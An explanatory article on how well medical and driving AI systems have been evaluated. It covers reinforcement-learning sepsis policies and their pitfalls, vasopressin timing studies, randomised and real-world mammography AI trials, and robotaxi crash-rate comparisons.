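At 50% agreement, a hospital with 3,855 patients would probably have no matching record. If one patient did match and survived, the researchers would multiply that patient's reward of 100 by 262,144 and divide by 3,855, giving an estimated value of 6,800 when the maximum possible is 100. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead. With only that one matching patient, it would estimate exactly 100, which would mean that every patient survives.

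The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of patients. It is roughly how many equally weighted patients would give an equally precise estimate:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is 100² / (9 + 91²), or about 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the tenth patient.

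Gottesman and colleagues, who include Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team, report an effective sample size of only a few dozen for a sepsis policy they tested on 3,855 patients. They take the figure from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which also used four-hour decisions about fluids and vasopressors. A larger database doesn't necessarily help much. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used similar methods to choose anti-clotting drugs for stroke patients. In one of its evaluations, which covered 44,894 patients, the largest weight was 980 trillion and the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.2%, far below the common rule of thumb of at least 10%.

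A policy that copies the doctors avoids the problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a policy identical to the doctors' estimated behaviour keeps the full sample size of 500, as it must under the formula. But such a policy recommends nothing new, and the further a policy departs from current practice, the less evidence the records contain about it. Gottesman and colleagues therefore expect the approach to be more reliable for refining existing treatments than for discovering new ones.

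*Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of the learned policies changed considerably with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers defined the task. Under some combinations, policies that chose treatments at random did better than the trained ones.

### Why giving no drugs scored well

Komorowski and colleagues also scored a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues noticed that it scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions. Patients with sepsis are unlikely to do better without these treatments, so the result probably reflects a fault in the model or the evaluation.

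The evaluation can leave out the patients who matter most. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are stable and get no drugs, and 76 of them survive. The other 20 are in shock. Doctors treat all of them and 10 survive, so the overall survival rate is 86%. A policy of never treating anyone matches what the doctors did only for the 80 stable patients, so weighted importance sampling estimates its survival rate at 95%. The patients in shock drop out of the estimate because doctors treated all of them.

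Jeter and colleagues could not get the original code, so they rebuilt the system from its published description. They used records of 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, about 40% of whom died. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a death rate of about 30%. Yet for one patient whose chart they print, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual minimum target. They attribute this to very sick patients often dying despite good care, which leads the program to associate the treatment with death and learn to avoid it. If the program then recommends different treatment from what the doctors gave such patients, the evaluation gives those patients' deaths almost no weight.

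Unlike the original, the rebuilt system used one-hour steps and a sicker group of patients, and a single chart can't show how often the program would withhold treatment. But the high score for giving no drugs comes from the original study. It is good reason to distrust the AI Clinician's high score, which came from the same method.

Jeter and colleagues also blame the reward. A vasopressor acts on blood pressure almost at once, but the program was rewarded only for survival up to 90 days later, not for restoring blood pressure. Better credit-assignment methods, like those researchers are developing for language-model agents, might help with the delay. Adding a reward for blood pressure has risks. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a program rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets could learn to give excessive doses that harm patients in the long run.

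### Reasons missing from the records

Even if doctors had tried every dose on every kind of patient, the estimates could still be wrong. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but their doctors can tell that 50 of them are getting worse. The drug helps both groups equally, but doctors give it mostly to those 50.

| | Drug given | Drug not given |
|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 20 of 40 survive (50%) | 4 of 10 survive (40%) |
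| Stable | 9 of 10 survive (90%) | 32 of 40 survive (80%) |
| All | 29 of 50 survive (58%) | 36 of 50 survive (72%) |

The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in each group, but survival among treated patients as a whole is 14 points lower than among untreated patients. The program can learn only from the bottom row, so it will recommend withholding the drug. Off-policy evaluation uses the same row and predicts that this would raise survival from the doctors' 65% to 72%, when it would actually fall to 60%.

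This is confounding, which occurs when something influences both the treatment and the result. It is a systematic error, so more records or a large effective sample size would not correct it. Gottesman and colleagues warn that early fluids can look harmful because the sickest patients may get them first.

Some of the missing reasons have nothing to do with the patient's measurements. Doctors normally stop a vasopressor when the patient has recovered, but they also stop it when the goal of treatment has changed from cure to comfort. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that historical intensive-care data have no label to distinguish the two. It calls copying the second pattern "toxic mimicry" and reports that a standard measure of prediction error did not detect it. The problem could be large, since studies have found that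 doctors withdrew life support from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died in intensive care.

### Cause and effect within a four-hour step

Averaging a patient's readings over four hours can hide an entire emergency. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 9:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:10, and the pressure is back to normal by 9:30. If the program averages everything from 8:00 to 12:00, the pressure looks normal, and the doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to somebody who didn't need it. Jeter and colleagues warn that the program could learn to do the same. Most of the readings in that average also come from after 9:10, so the program learns to make the decision using information the doctor didn't yet have.

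The recommended remedy is to pair each action with the readings from the step before. This keeps later information out, but Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) show in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that it can reverse cause and effect. In the example, the readings from 4:00 to 8:00 are normal. The vasopressor comes next, and the fall in pressure appears after it, as though the drug had caused it. In real records of intensive-care patients on insulin, Frost and colleagues found that when a glucose reading and the dose change that followed it fell in the same step, the order came out reversed in more than 70% of cases.

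Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A program simulating a competent clinician produced the training records. Two standard offline methods did substantially better than that clinician when trained on records with the original timing. When the researchers rearranged the records into four-hour steps, every program trained on them did worse than the clinician.

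Retrospective evaluation overestimated the results of programs trained on the averaged records by a factor of 1.5 to 3, because it used the same rearranged records. This evaluation relied on a second model that learns to predict the rewards, rather than on the reweighting described above. The losses may be smaller in a real hospital, because doctors tend to act when a patient gets worse, whereas the simulator set the times of decisions at random. But four-hour steps are standard in sepsis research, and 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had rearranged their data into regular intervals.

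### When to start vasopressin

The first vasopressor that doctors give in septic shock is norepinephrine. If it isn't enough, they can add vasopressin, but there is little evidence from randomised trials on when to do so. A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), trained a model for this single decision, choosing every hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, so the model got feedback much more often than the AI Clinician did.

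The OVISS study used the records of 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five hospitals in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from the 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

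When a patient's treatment agreed with the model, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the test patients died (odds of 0.68), and 19% lower odds (0.55) would correspond to a risk of about 36%. This conversion is rough because Kalimouttou and colleagues compared agreement hour by hour, not over whole stays.

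Weighted importance sampling also favoured the model over the doctors, but on the 628 test patients from the California hospitals alone, the estimate was too imprecise to show which was better. The doctors' treatment seldom matched the model's advice exactly, even with only one drug to decide on. Of 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the model advised it, 338 (14%) got it in the hour the model recommended.

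The link between early vasopressin and survival may be confounded. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who start the drug early may also watch the patient more closely, which could save lives whatever the drug does. The model also had no information on the source of the infection or on when doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess.

Their defence rests partly on a calculation of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. For a risk ratio R above 1, this "E-value" is

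E = R + √(R(R − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio reasonably approximates the risk ratio. Here that is √0.81 = 0.9, and inverting it to get a number above 1 gives R = 1.11. E is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46, as Kalimouttou and colleagues report. The hidden factor would need to be associated with both agreement and death by a ratio of at least 1.46, after accounting for everything in the records.

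A weaker factor could still make the result statistically insignificant. The same formula gives 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91. Neither figure seems high for intensive care, where a decision to stop trying to cure a patient changes the risk of death by much more than 46% and could easily affect whether doctors add another drug.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two checks that should find no association if the analysis is sound. Agreement with the model was not clearly associated with whether deaths fell in odd or even hours, and a blanket rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began was not clearly associated with mortality. The first check is weak reassurance, because a hidden illness would make death more likely in odd and even hours alike.

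The main result was also sensitive to the settings. When the researchers lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval that included 1. The association was also not statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. Each change produces a somewhat different rule, so these results don't refute the main result, but they make it look less secure.

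Earlier trials are another reason for doubt. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, calls the benefit in OVISS larger than expected and advises caution. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, Natalie Achamallah, who directs critical-care education at Cottage Health, said OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. She did think it showed that patients do better when doctors start vasopressin earlier.

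### The randomised trial

A randomised trial, VASSPR, has since tested that second claim by comparing two policies for starting vasopressin at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. One recommended adding it when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 µg/kg/min in norepinephrine equivalents, and the other recommended waiting until 0.4. According to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, each hospital started with a randomly chosen policy and switched every month. Doctors could depart from the recommendation for any patient. Because the schedule determined the policy, doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment could not put sicker patients in one group, as they can in old records.

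The results appeared in October 2026 and covered 3,959 patients. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that 31.8% of patients died within 28 days under the early policy and 33.0% under the late one, not a significant difference. Among the patients whose treatment the policies were most likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early policy and 42.7% under the late one. In Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia*, Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting the drug.

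The trial doesn't support the idea that earlier vasopressin saves lives, but it doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the one in OVISS. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower a death rate of 33.0% to 28.5%, a reduction of 4.5 percentage points. The trial would show a smaller difference because the policies changed treatment for only some patients. If only the additional 25% who received vasopressin benefited, the difference would be about 1.1 points. If all 68% who received it benefited, because the others got it sooner, the difference would be about 3.1 points. The observed difference was 1.2 points, and with groups of about 2,000 the margin of error is roughly 3 points either way, before accounting for the grouping of patients by hospital.

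VASSPR also tested a fixed threshold, while the OVISS model uses the time since shock began, organ function and lactate as well as the norepinephrine dose. Even a clear result against early vasopressin would therefore not show whether the model can identify the patients who benefit. But the model recommends the drug for 87% of patients, so most of its advice amounts to giving vasopressin more often and sooner, much as the early policy did.

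Hospitals would have to decide at random which patients get the model's recommendations to test the model itself. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials must come before any use at the bedside. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in this field, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three teams had tested their model in a prospective trial on people, two had used a simulator, and 45 had relied entirely on old records.

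## Breast screening: AI and radiologists compared in a randomised trial

Tests of AI on patients are further along in breast screening than in sepsis treatment. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their screening images read with or without AI, then waited two years to see which cancers the readers had missed.

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, at least every three years. Radiologists recall a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. Those tests may include a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for a laboratory to examine. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading.

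### Misses that surface later

Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, the Cambridge radiologist Fiona Gilbert says in NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* If radiologists overlook a cancer, nobody knows at the time. Doctors may later diagnose it as an interval cancer, which is one found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

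At the rates in the Swedish trial, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year without AI will see about 25 that lead to a cancer diagnosis and about nine that precede an interval cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found nothing abnormal in 69% of them, even in retrospect. At that rate, the radiologist would have perhaps three misses a year to learn from, and may hear of them two years late, if at all. Experts need much quicker and clearer feedback than this to develop reliable intuition.

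Biopsies can't fill the gap, because women who are not recalled don't have one. A test that checks only the cases somebody already suspects makes the readers look better than they are, an error called verification bias. In the trial's control group, radiologists found 262 cancers at screening. On the day, those were all the cancers anyone knew about, so the radiologists' sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%. Over the next two years doctors diagnosed 93 interval cancers, and the figure fell to 74%. Even that may be too high, since a slow-growing cancer that radiologists overlook in one round and find in the next never counts as a miss. (Some interval cancers, on the other hand, may have been too small to see at screening, or not there at all.)

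Verification bias can also make an AI program look worse than it is. Suppose a developer runs a new program on old mammograms, and it flags a woman whom both radiologists had cleared. She had no biopsy, so the developer may count the flag as a false alarm even if she had cancer.

Developers can reduce errors in training labels by waiting for later screening results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Vara did this for its program. Vara labelled mammograms "normal", "benign" or "malignant" using biopsy results and radiologists' reports and annotations, and used results from later screening rounds to confirm the normal labels. The training and validation set had more than 2 million images, and radiologists outlined findings by hand on over 200,000 of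 them. These labels should be far more reliable than those that software extracts from chest X-ray reports, although a cancer that no radiologist noticed in either round would still be labelled normal.

### How the Swedish trial worked

The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. 172 women opted out, and the researchers randomised the other 105,934. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the AI group, Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding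 was an obvious false alarm.

Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with a score of 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before switching on the marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

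MASAI therefore compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and did not test AI alone. A radiologist read every mammogram and made the final decision. The radiologists often overruled the program, recalling only 39% of the women in its highest risk category. The trial also can't separate the effect of the program's marks from the effect of knowing its score. Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis, said the results do not support replacing health-care professionals with AI (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, The ASCO Post).

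The table combines the figures from Hernström and colleagues with the two-year results from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
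| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those without it (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in cancers found is 9% to 51%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, and the reduction in hours of work may be different.

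### Why 82 against 93 is not a proven reduction

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Many reports, including Lund University's own statement, announced a 12% reduction, and The ASCO Post's headline reported a lower rate of interval cancers. The difference is 11 cancers, or one for every 4,800 women screened, and counts this small vary a good deal by chance.

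The ratio of the two rates is 0.88. The usual formula for its margin of error uses the two counts:

√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.297, and e^0.297 is about 1.35. Dividing and multiplying 0.88 by 1.35 gives the limits of the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 and 1.18, which match those Gommers and colleagues report. The true effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. To show a reduction, the whole interval would have to lie below 1. With 93 cancers in the control group, the AI group would have needed 68 or fewer, a reduction of about 27%.

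But the researchers had designed the trial to find out whether screening with AI missed more cancers, since it would remove the second reader from most mammograms. They decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, about 19 extra cases in a group of this size. This is a non-inferiority trial, and the 20% is its margin. The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so the method passed.

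The trial narrowly passed its non-inferiority test. By the same formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have put the upper limit at 1.21, too high to show non-inferiority, even though the AI group would still have had fewer interval cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues' acknowledgement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls the 12% reduction non-significant.

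The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds: 75 invasive cancers versus 89, 38 larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced versus 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes versus 59. These comparisons are descriptive, and the same formula gives confidence intervals that include no difference for all three. The results are encouraging, but they are not independent confirmation because the categories overlap.

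### Overdiagnosis and other objections

Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. The table gives some reason for concern, because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer were diagnosed later. In total, 420 cancers were diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although two random groups of similar size should have had about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. The rest must be cancers that women in the control group also had but nobody had diagnosed within two years. The next screening round may find some of these, and others might never have caused symptoms.

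Overdiagnosis also affects the gain in sensitivity, since every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to 77% (273 of 355) and remove about half of the gain.

Hernström and colleagues reply that the extra cancers were mostly of kinds that matter. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype, against 6 in the control group. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is the most common in situ cancer, and its low-grade form is the one most associated with overdiagnosis. Each group had three cases of that form. This reply is fair but incomplete, because 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. If AI brought diagnoses forward,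 radiologists should find fewer cancers, and especially fewer advanced ones, among the women in the AI group at the next screening round.

The trial also can't show whether AI saves lives. Kristina Lång, who leads it, says in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that deaths from breast cancer take a long time to evaluate, so researchers use interval cancers as a substitute. This substitute is reasonable because interval cancers tend to be aggressive, but the trial showed only that AI was not much worse on that measure.

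A further objection is that MASAI tested one program on one make of mammography machine, in one region and for one round of screening, with mostly experienced radiologists. Swedish radiologists also recall few women, about 2% in this trial. Studies with other software also found gains, but smaller ones. Hernström and colleagues cite two, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised detection by 4% to 5%.

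The product has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on old mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did not improve on the interval cancers, which they had missed (44.5%, compared with 45.0% before). Training on cancers that radiologists found could produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram. The trial of version 1.7 is still decent evidence about version 2.1, since the newer version did at least about as well on both groups.

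### Germany: AI in ordinary use

The largest study outside Sweden, PRAIM, included 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of its authors work for Vara, whose program it tested. The program tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided what Vara calls a safety net. If a radiologist judged one of these mammograms clear, the program showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could reconsider the judgment or dismiss the alert.

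Eisemann and colleagues report adjusted detection rates of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two radiologists used the program and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses that the radiologists would otherwise have missed. The radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that the program had tagged as normal.

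The adjustment matters a lot because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly for its better zoom. This put more of the likely cancers in the control group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only 8%, but among mammograms without the tag they were 15.7 and 12.5, a difference of 25%.

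Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis because of this. They gave most weight to the mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the tag and which radiologists read them. A check with a made-up intervention, which should have had no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way. PRAIM shows that the approach is workable in ordinary clinics with five makes of machine, but its estimate of the benefit is less reliable than MASAI's.

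The breakdown by cancer type also makes overdiagnosis look like a larger problem. DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the extra 1 cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers (from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000) was not statistically significant. The study appeared before results for interval cancers were available. Until they are, nobody knows how often the radiologists were right in the 1,156 cases where they dismissed an alert.

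### Rollout and the next trial

Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Britain has started a larger trial, EDITH, which is meant to include about 660,000 women at 30 centres. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that the trial will randomly assign women to standard double reading or to one of two forms of AI-assisted reading. In one form the program grades the mammogram before the specialists see it, and in the other it examines the images after they do, according to NDTV. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says recruitment will take three years. British women are also screened only every three years, so a full count of interval cancers will take longer than in Sweden.

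Some researchers want to go further and leave most mammograms to the program. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. In a calculation on old images, radiologists who read only the examinations that the program rated as high-risk would have had about 70% less to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. MASAI does not directly support leaving mammograms to the program alone, because every woman in that trial had at least one human reader.

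### When the human standard moves

Evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, suggests that using AI may change how well doctors perform without it. All these comparisons treat that unaided performance as fixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the two areas where AI most clearly helps doctors to spot things in images. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

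A fall of six percentage points is large, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational and covered only a few months on either side of the change. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study also doesn't show that the doctors had lost a skill, since they may have paid less attention without the program. One study of this design is only a reason to look for the effect elsewhere.

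If the same thing happens in mammography, it could have exaggerated the AI's benefit in MASAI, because the same radiologists read for both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women, which were 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these women from the final totals leaves roughly 7.2 and 4.5 per 1,000 for those who joined later. The unaided rate did fall, but the later figure is based on only about 58 cancers, so the drop could easily be chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that the gap widened because the radiologists were learning to use the program and had come to trust it more.

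## Robotaxis and human drivers: what the crash counts show

Breast-screening programmes usually learn of the cancers they missed within a few years. A company that runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis, gets feedback on its worst mistakes far less often. On the city streets where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury about once in 5 million miles, or about once in 400 years of driving at 12,000 miles a year. Most comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers therefore rely on less serious crashes, and their results depend heavily on which of those crashes the researchers count.

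### Driverless and supervised cars

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation by level. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise need a driver who stays alert and can take over at any moment. A Level 3 system lets the driver stop supervising in some conditions, but the driver must step in when asked. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving without supervision, but only in certain places or weather. Level 5, which would work everywhere, doesn't exist yet.

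The crash record of a Level 2 system reflects both the car and the driver, because an alert driver prevents crashes the system would have had and a bored one may not. The same is true of a Level 4 car being tested with an employee at the wheel, so a fair comparison needs crash data from cars with no driver aboard. Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote employee, but the car still does the driving.

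### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body financed by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required from companies since 2021. Police records of human crashes are not directly comparable with these reports, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot.

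The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents once they removed duplicates. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, those that involved no real crash, and two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, leaving aside the costly sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver aboard.

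| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The figures for single cities are much less certain. Austin's two crashes are compatible with anything from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. The overall reduction barely depends on the mix of cities, even though the human total gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most, while Waymo did a third of its driving in San Francisco. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city, they would have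 had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The choice of which incidents to count matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases would give a rate 88% below it. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 incidents that the researchers set aside should have been counted. That seems unlikely, because the police had some involvement in 16% of the incidents set aside across all companies. Adding the same share of Waymo's would raise its total from 64 to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

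Counting injury crashes takes less judgement, and Waymo's rate of these crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers. Part of this gap arises because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured how empty cars affect severity in a sample of 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of human crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity. They can't explain why Waymo had fewer crashes.

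Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. The data therefore don't support the suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them. In crashes between two vehicles, another driver ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle twice. For human drivers as a whole, the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. Jang, whose method doesn't need mileage data, found a similar pattern across all the companies, with about 12 crashes in which the robotaxi hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind.

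Jang's study also had a labelling problem like the one in chest X-ray collections. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the crashes using the companies' own descriptions. In 26 cases the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang concluded that the model's labels reflected the companies' framing, and used the contact points instead for the rear-end comparison.

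IIHS is financially independent of Waymo, but it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. The researchers excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time, but couldn't match human and Waymo driving by time of day. Their San Francisco area also includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

### Waymo's own figures

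Waymo reported 220.6 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Its newer figures, which run to the end of June, are 271.3 million miles and 95%. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by its own researchers.

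Waymo's benchmark for human drivers uses police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, it also assumes that the police hear of only 68% of human crashes. Applying that correction alone to the IIHS injury rate for human drivers in Phoenix raises it from 1.33 to 1.96 per million miles, almost the same as Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. The two rates are about as close in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the corrected IIHS rate is only 1.87, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

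Most of that difference probably comes from comparing Waymo with dense city streets rather than the whole Bay Area, though the two sets of figures also cover different years. Against the higher benchmark, Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with about 76% fewer in the IIHS data. The adjustment is reasonable because dense streets have more crashes, but it is large enough that outsiders should check it. Waymo publishes the data they would need. Quartz reports that critics want more evaluations that don't involve the company.

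Waymo gives each result as a percentage reduction and as a number of crashes avoided, from which readers can calculate the expected and actual counts. In the March edition, "94%" and "47 fewer" mean that about 50 crashes were expected and 3 happened. The table shows the counts calculated this way from Waymo's June edition. The last column allows only for chance variation in Waymo's own count.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
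|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

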